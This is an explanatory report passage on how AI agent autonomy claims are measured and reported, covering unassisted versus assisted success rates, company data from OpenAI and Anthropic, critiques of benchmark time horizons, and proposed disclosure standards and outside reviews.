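Retrying also requires that a failed attempt does no damage. *APIFlow-Bench* makes this point about agents that change things in other software, since a second attempt does not undo a mistaken refund or recall an email. A company could have the agent work on a copy first, but would still need a way to notice the failure. In Li and colleagues' tests, many failed runs ended normally after the agent had changed records, so nothing prompted another attempt.

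When no automatic check exists, a person may have to choose the successful attempt. The agent did not make that choice, so a pass@4 of 99% that depends on it is not an unassisted success rate.

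## How much of the work people did

In most benchmarks, nobody can help the agent once a run has started, so a pass is the agent's own work. In a workplace, people answer the agent's questions, correct its mistakes and finish what it leaves undone. A company can therefore measure a high success rate on the tasks it delegates to agents even when people did part of the work.

### Where people's work enters

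People can contribute at six stages of a delegated task:

| Stage | Example | Is it an intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and specifying the task | A researcher decides which experiment to run and what would count as success | No |
| Preparing the environment | An engineer writes tests and gives the agent access to the right files | No |
| Answering questions | The user picks one of two designs the agent has proposed | Yes |
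| Correcting | The user points out that the agent is editing the wrong file | Yes |
| Checking | A colleague reads the code and runs it | No, if the colleague changes nothing |
| Finishing | The user rewrites the last function by hand | Yes, but the record may end before this happens |

An unassisted success can still take a lot of human time. Suppose a task would take a person three hours. If the user spends 20 minutes writing the instruction and 40 minutes checking the result, the agent has saved only two of the three hours, even though it worked alone.

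Work that people do before an agent's run can decide much of the outcome. The Decoder, an AI news site, described a group of projects in which agents modernised scientific software. People set the goals, success criteria and validation methods, and agents wrote the code. In one project, a researcher wanted to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles a genome from many short fragments, and first built a test set-up with separate training and validation data. GPT-5.5, possibly working alone, then found changes that cut the running time on real human data by nearly 15%.

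Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people and the company's coding agent, Claude Code, divide decisions in everyday use, based on about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These percentages count every decision equally, so they don't show how much each side contributed to the result.

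The same study suggests that the user's knowledge affects whether the agent succeeds. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task. Sessions with novices ended in "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value and month, but the ratings could still exaggerate the effect. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly for the user could also lower their rating.

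### One record, five percentages

Suppose people delegate 100 tasks to an agent. It completes 40 alone and 20 with help, and it fails 20. The outcomes of the other 20 are unknown, perhaps because the users closed the session without comment. This record supports at least five percentages:

| Percentage | Fraction | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 ÷ 100 | Unassisted successes as a share of all tasks |
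| 50% | 40 ÷ 80 | Unassisted successes as a share of tasks with known outcomes |
| 60% | 60 ÷ 100 | All successes as a share of all tasks |
| 67% | 40 ÷ 60 | Unassisted successes as a share of all successes |
| 75% | 60 ÷ 80 | All successes as a share of tasks with known outcomes |

The 40% and the 50% are unassisted success rates. The 60% and the 75% include tasks that people helped with, so neither is a rate of tasks completed "autonomously". The 67% is the easiest to misuse, because failures don't affect it. An agent that completed four tasks alone and two with help, and failed the other 94, would also score 67%.

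If none of the 20 tasks with unknown outcomes was an unassisted success, the rate is 40%, and if all of them were, it is 60%. The 50% figure assumes that the unknown tasks had the same rate of unassisted success as the known ones. The true rate could be higher or lower, since some users leave without saying anything because they have what they wanted and others because they have given up.

When a user gives the agent a hint, nobody finds out whether it would have completed the task without one. If help never turned a success into a failure, the agent would have completed between 40 and 60 of the 80 tasks with known outcomes by itself, or 50% to 75%. An unassisted success rate from a workplace therefore accurately measures what the agent did alone, but it can understate what the agent could have done alone. A benchmark with nobody available to help does not have this problem.

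Evaluators also have to decide where one task ends and the next begins. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, each starting with a prompt from the user. Suppose a user asks for a chart, then for different colours, then for a new label. One evaluator could count this as three tasks the agent completed alone, and another as one task with two interventions.

Counting tasks as assisted or unassisted also gives a one-word confirmation the same weight as two hours of repairs. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measures human time instead. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. On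 this one task, the newer model reduced the working time people needed to reach a given result. That could happen even if the share of tasks completed without help stayed the same.

### OpenAI's records of delegated research

The most detailed company figures come from OpenAI, which studied the tasks its own researchers gave to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judged from the records whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long each would take a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, the same choice that turns 40% into 50% in the example above.

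Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention. That group's unassisted success rate was therefore less than half its overall success rate. For example, if agents had succeeded on 60% of the group's tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30% alone.

Fortune (2026) described this group as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours". The hours are OpenAI's estimates of how long the tasks would take a person, and an agent might have finished some of them in minutes.

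In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed with estimates of unassisted success. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Delegated tasks | Period | Unassisted success |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
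| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models and serves their answers to users | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

In the last row, the 75% of tasks that agents did not complete unassisted can include tasks they completed with help. The row therefore does not support the statement that agents "fail 75%" of such tasks, which appears in the summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026). In the 100-task example, the unassisted success rate is 40%, but the agent is known to have failed only 20 tasks.

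OpenAI had updated its method by November, so the September and November results do not form one series. The March and October figures both use the new method, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise may not come entirely from better agents.

The last two rows of the table show how much this could matter. If researchers delegated only model-serving code, agents would succeed alone 25% of the time. If 39% of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were model-serving code, the rate would be

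0.39 × 79 + 0.61 × 25 = 46%

A change in the mix of tasks could produce almost the whole rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The mix did shift somewhat in a way that would raise the success rate. OpenAI found in September that agents' work on monitoring had grown notably since January. But researchers were also delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would tend to lower success rates. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person limits the effect of changes in length, but not of changes in the kind of task. Models also improved considerably on fixed benchmarks over the same months, so the mix is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

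The 46% is also a share of delegated tasks, not of research. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement. The interviewees said that the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from people, but that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

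Agents' share of running time is weak evidence of how much they contributed to the results, because running time includes failed runs. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If each researcher also worked one eight-hour day, agents would account for 85% of the combined time.

### Anthropic's records of deployed agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study of deployed agents examined how much people let them do. In Claude Code, it measured the length of each turn, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or the user stopped it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it.

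Two measures of human involvement showed opposite trends with user experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750. But new users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something needs attention.

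If turns are independent, a four-turn session has a 31% chance of at least one interruption when users interrupt 9% of turns, and a 19% chance when they interrupt 5%. Counting sessions without interruptions would therefore make the agent look less autonomous with the experienced users, even though they gave it more freedom.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent that does not need help. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and found that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had received enough help to continue on their own.

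Counting only interruptions also misses the help Claude asked for. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to request passwords or other access (12%), which a better-prepared environment might have made unnecessary.

Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Together, these changes are good evidence that people needed to step in less, but they do not show how often Claude Code succeeded without help. An average of 3.3 could mean that nearly every session had three or four interventions, or that two-thirds had none and the rest had about ten.

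For agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic could see only individual tool calls, such as a command or a search. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of nearly a million calls. The share was 87% for the simplest work and 67% for the most complex. The 27% of calls with no apparent human involvement is not the share of tasks that agents did alone, because an agent that makes 200 calls counts 100 times as much as one that makes two. Anthropic also could not see whether customers reviewed the work later in their own software.

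Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, and called this gap a "deployment overhang". It compared the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledged that the two are not directly comparable. The smooth growth in turn length is better evidence, because it suggests people were making fuller use of abilities the models already had.

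In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a measure of how much AI research is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI had done the work in each category, and a separate Claude-based evaluator rated the category's automation level from 0 to 5.

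In August, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous. Someone could therefore say that AI did over 90%, about 26% or 0% of the work, depending on which level of autonomy they meant.

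Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things and should not be compared. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its AI research work, weighted by human working time, and includes work people kept for themselves. OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks people chose to delegate. Outsiders have little chance to check Anthropic's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

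### Why workplace horizons are shorter than benchmark horizons

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam used company records to argue that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam compared benchmark estimates of how long a task agents can complete 80% of the time with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on 13 October.

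Most of the benchmark figures are converted from other measures. Naam estimated METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Another comparison uses AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that extended METR's trend.

| Benchmark-based 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's records | Compared with Google's records |
|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for the matching models | 33 times longer | 41 times longer |
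| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times longer | 114 times longer |
| ECI estimate for the leading models on 1 September | 133 times longer | 177 times longer |

The estimate in the last row is 26.7 hours, so the ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

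OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a doubling scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's type of curve through the two rates gives:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. This horizon hardly changed over seven months, which supports Naam's claim of slow growth. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend. These horizons are approximate, because each curve rests on only two rates and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. They still suggest that the case for slow progress depends heavily on choosing the 80% horizon.

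The gap at 50% is also smaller, though still large. METR's horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours (a working week), 18 times the October figure.

Naam attributes the gap partly to automatic grading, which favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones people do at work. Epoch AI makes a similar point about METR's tasks, contrasting fine-tuning a small language model with coordinating five projects and a million lines of code when nobody has defined success. Naam credits METR with trying to reduce this difference in its November update. In that update, Kinniment and colleagues also say that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

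Naam lists three objections to the argument: the ECI might not be the best measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and some delegated tasks might be impossible.

The objection to the ECI has some merit. Converting an index into hours adds error, and Barry's tests showed that the choice of curve alone can double an 80% horizon. An error of that size would matter, but it is much smaller than a factor of 33.

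If Anthropic was ahead, that could explain part of the largest ratios, which use the leading models from any company, but not the 33-fold gap, because that gap compares OpenAI's records with estimates for the same models. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

The objection about impossible tasks is much stronger, because a few of them can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, as in the earlier example with a slope of 0.6, and 15% of the tasks delegated to it cannot succeed, whatever their length. To reach 80% overall, the system has to pass 94% of the remaining tasks, and it does that only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less. Its 80% horizon therefore falls by a factor of five, while its 50% horizon falls by only a third, to about 2 hours 40 minutes.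 If 20% or more of the tasks were impossible, the system could not have an 80% horizon at all.

Unnecessary help limits how high the rate of unassisted success can go. If users step into 15% of tasks however well the agent is doing, the rate can't exceed 85%. The limit is the same if the classifier wrongly rejects 15% of good results. Benchmarks have faulty tasks and graders too, but METR checks its tasks and nobody interrupts the runs.

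The estimates of human time may not be comparable either. On METR's own code, its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a task that METR would label as five hours might count as one hour or less at OpenAI. Correcting for a difference of that size would shrink the 33-fold gap to about two- to seven-fold.

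Researchers' choice of which tasks to delegate could bias the comparison in either direction. They may delegate tasks that suit agents, which would raise the success rate, or tedious problems they are stuck on, which would lower it. They may also do the easiest work themselves because explaining it would take longer than doing it.

A difference in human times and a modest share of tasks that could not count as unassisted successes would together be enough to explain the 33-fold gap. Nobody has measured either effect in OpenAI's records, so part of the gap may come from real weaknesses in the agents, such as difficulty with unclear goals or large codebases. Naam's figures therefore do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, but they are a good reason for managers not to assume that staff can delegate tasks as long as the benchmark horizon and leave them unattended.

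## What evaluators should report

A manager who reads that an agent completes 60% of tasks autonomously usually cannot tell whether people helped, which tasks the evaluator left out, or whether the agent would succeed again. The evaluator often knows these things or could find them out fairly easily. If evaluators published a few facts next to the percentage, readers could check each of the five premises behind a claim of autonomy.

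### A minimum for each premise

| Premise | What to publish | What readers can then do |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks represent the work | The source of the tasks, the number and success rate for each kind, and every exclusion with its reason | Reweight the score to match their own work |
| A pass means the work is complete | The rule for passing, the type of grader, and the shares of passes and fails that a human check overturned | Correct the score for grading errors |
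| The tested system is the one in the claim | The model version, scaffold, tools, approval settings and limits on steps, time and money | Compare the tested system with the product they would use |
| Success would recur | The number of runs per task, a 95% interval, and the share of tasks passed every time | Separate steady success from luck |
| People did none of the credited work | The number and type of interventions, the time people spent on preparation and checking, and the number of unknown outcomes | Calculate an unassisted success rate and the time saved |

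Evaluators who have not measured everything in the table can say so. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection of records about how AI models are evaluated, treats every missing field as "a claim not made". This rule is useful for readers too. If an evaluator gives no error rate for the grader, the percentage is the share of runs the grader accepted, and the evaluator has made no claim about how many of those runs contained good work.

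### What existing proposals ask for

Several groups have proposed reporting standards, mostly for benchmarks. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues has 13 items on reporting, and also covers faults in tasks and graders. Six of the reporting items concern openness and validity, and include publishing the tasks and evaluation code, guarding against leaked answers, and explaining why the tasks measure the intended ability. Three concern flaws the designers could not remove, including how much those flaws affect the scores. The other four cover statistical significance, guidance on interpreting the results, and comparisons with baselines.

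Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs with new models and benchmarks by default, with restricted access where necessary. They also recommend a common log format and a public list of each benchmark's known faults.

For agents that operate a computer through its screen, Dong and colleagues ask evaluators to report the versions of the operating system, applications and scaffold packages, and what the agent may look up online. They also ask for the grader's false-fail rate, the hardware, the prices and the date of the test. For each failure, evaluators should state whether the task, the recorded evidence, the grader or the agent was at fault.

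They also propose a measure of cost:

cost per verified success = total cost ÷ number of verified successes

If each attempt costs \$2 and 40% succeed, the cost per success is \$5. Dong and colleagues count the cost of running the model, its tools and the environment, and of verifying the result. They don't mention the time people spend preparing the task or rescuing the agent. If a person paid \$50 an hour spends 12 minutes preparing each attempt, each attempt costs \$10 more, and the cost per success rises to \$30.

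In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), a draft on testing language models and agents with automatically graded benchmarks. NIST describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. The last of the draft's three parts covers analysis and reporting. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST asks evaluators in this part to quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual test items, and qualify their claims. It also lists releasing transcripts, the step-by-step records of runs, as an emerging practice.

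NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3) warns that common analyses of benchmark results may rely on unstated assumptions or mix up different notions of performance. In separate advice on cheating, NIST suggests that evaluators review transcripts and standardise what agents are allowed to do on each benchmark.

The UK AI Security Institute works on guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union. The network completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. In it, the network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, acknowledge what they leave out, record each change they make while tuning a test, and check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

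However, the network put agent evaluations and the interpretation of results outside the document's scope. For agents, it refers readers to other work, including the NIST draft and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members were still discussing open questions about agent evaluation when they met in Seoul that month. Canada's industry department, ISED, has published broader principles for all kinds of evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* and describes them as consistent with the NIST and network guidance.

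These proposals share several recommendations: evaluators should explain what a score is meant to measure, describe the test in enough detail for others to understand it, and disclose errors and limitations. They differ more in emphasis, such as whether repeated runs are essential. The Princeton researchers objected that the NIST draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they want several runs per task to be a basic requirement.

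The main gap is that neither the checklist nor the papers by Kirgis and Dong include the number of interventions or the time people spent preparing the tasks among the things evaluators should report. This is understandable for benchmarks, where nobody helps the agent during a run. But an evaluator could follow any of these standards closely and still not establish how autonomous an agent would be in a workplace. A complete log might show a user's corrections during the run, but it would not show preparation beforehand or repairs afterwards.

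Princeton University's comment comes closest to filling the gap. It recommends that evaluators say whether a result is meant to support augmentation, where a person stays involved, or automation, where the agent works alone. Evaluators would still need to record what people did during the test.

On 24 November, NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), invited comments on how to evaluate uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have AI to help them. An uplift study compares people who have the AI with people who don't. It can find a large benefit even if the agent never finishes a task alone, so it cannot replace an unassisted success rate.

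### How far practice falls short

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks in 2025. Eight were reported without acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation, and none met all 13 reporting criteria. The missing acknowledgements are the more serious problem, because readers cannot allow for weaknesses they have not heard about, and Zhu and colleagues found substantial faults in several of these benchmarks. Falling short of the full checklist is less serious, because missing one item was enough. Even BIRD, a benchmark of database queries that Zhu and colleagues cite as an example of high-quality reporting, must have missed at least one.

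Ten benchmarks are too few for a precise rate across the whole field, and practice has changed since. Kirgis and colleagues note that the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs with their scores. But the EvalEval Coalition, whose project covers many more evaluations, still finds that scores "routinely" appear without the prompts, the settings or the identity of the evaluator. The coalition uses its own list of fields instead of the checklist, so its work does not update the 80% figure.

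Both efforts examine how evaluators document their tests. A company can quote even a well-documented score in an announcement without the documentation, so the most important facts need to appear next to the percentage.

### One claim, rewritten

Suppose a company announces, "Our agent completes 60% of tasks autonomously." The company, system and all numbers in this example are invented. A full version of the announcement might read as follows.

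> In October, Example Ltd drew 300 office requests at random from its records, excluded 60 that needed phone calls or missing files, and tested its agent on the other 240 (120 spreadsheet, 72 document and 48 scheduling tasks). The agent used model M 2.1 in scaffold S 4.0, with a browser, a command line, no approval step and a limit of \$5 per run. It ran each task four times. It passed 60% of runs without help (95% interval: 54% to 66%), and another 12.5% only after someone stepped in. It passed 50% of the tasks without help all four times. Programs graded the runs, and experts who rechecked 100 of the unaided passes and 100 of the failures overturned 8 passes and 5 failures. People spent an average of 12 minutes per task writing the instruction and collecting files.

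To save space, this version leaves out the success rate for each kind of task, which the company could put in a table. Readers can still adjust the 60% for grading errors and excluded requests. If 8% of the unassisted passes were wrong, the 60% falls to about 55%, and counting wrongly rejected runs would add back at most 1.4 points. The recheck was small, so the true share of wrong passes could be from about 4% to 15%. If the agent could do none of the excluded requests, it would complete 48% of all 300.

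The disclosure also protects the company from unfair comparisons. A competitor that counted assisted runs as successes would have reported 72.5% for the same agent and test. Without the last sentence of the statement, a customer would probably conclude that the competitor's agent was better.

### Cost, leaked tasks and the wish for one number

Evaluators can publish much of this information with almost no extra work, because they already know how many tasks they excluded, which model they used and what spending limit they set for each run. Repeated runs, grader checks and log reading are expensive. The International Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

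Reading every log would often be impractical. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers collected 6,390 transcripts by running nine models ten times on each of 71 hacking tasks. Many of the transcripts had more than 10,000 words. If the average were 10,000, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours to read them all, or roughly two years of full-time work. A random sample of 200 would take about 133 hours.

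AI models can read the rest of the logs. Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection about cost by noting that a model reads each log only a few times, whereas an agent must process its growing history at every step of a new run. They argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. They are probably right when nobody has yet examined the grader, since more runs would repeat its errors. Their argument is less convincing when an agent has attempted each task only once, because reading logs can't show how often it would succeed again.

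Published tasks and logs can end up in the data that companies use to train new models, so the checklist's requirements for open data and for protection against contamination can conflict. But the minimum disclosures in the table above do not require publishing the tasks. An evaluator can describe the source and mix of the tasks, release a few examples, and keep the rest secret.

Secret tests already exist. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST would grade models on data reserved for the programme. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that the programme will begin with models that process images and text, so it doesn't yet help with agents. Outsiders found many of the faults in public benchmarks by examining the tasks, but they can't examine a secret test's tasks unless the evaluator gives them access.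 Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend giving independent evaluators restricted access.

A third objection is that most readers want one number, and some, such as insurance underwriters, will not read a log. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that these readers include people with no technical training, because evaluation results increasingly feed into certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. Dong and colleagues agree that the success rate is still the right main figure, and the proposed standard allows evaluators to lead with it.

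A claim of autonomy should lead with the unassisted success rate, along with its interval, the kind of task and the name of the system. The invented example would become "60% of 240 office tasks without help (54% to 66%), M 2.1 in S 4.0", which is short enough for a headline or a table. Naming the system also prevents the common mistake of reading the result as a measure of the model alone. Hardy and colleagues found that the same data can rank complete systems reliably but rank the underlying models much less reliably.

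### Confidential evidence and outside reviewers

Confidentiality is a harder objection to answer for figures from inside companies, because logs of real work can contain customers' data, details of unreleased products and research ideas. The study of hacking transcripts handled a milder version of this problem by calling the two developers "A" and "B". Hiding names works for some comparisons, but not for a claim about a named company's own work.

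An alternative is to let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is a demanding test of this approach. It measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not an autonomy percentage, but the same arrangement could apply to either. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

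Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It redacted most of METR's strongest evidence, saying it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

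METR could still publish a fairly detailed conclusion. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It also showed how much the answer depended on the method:

| Calculation | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
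| The same index with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny also reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, a figure METR called substantially uncertain. Readers therefore have the estimate, its range and some reasons to doubt it, but they cannot check whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

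An outside reviewer can also correct a company's public wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

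METR has disagreed with Anthropic on larger points as well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was small and its questions were poorly framed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the kinds of private evidence METR saw for that earlier report, such as an internal review and the survey questions, but does not reproduce them.

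A reviewer could do the same for a confidential autonomy percentage. It could inspect a random sample of logs, then publish how many tasks the company counted, how many it excluded, how often people stepped in and how often the grader was wrong. These counts would do little to help a competitor build better models, so the company and the reviewer should agree before the work starts that the company cannot redact them.
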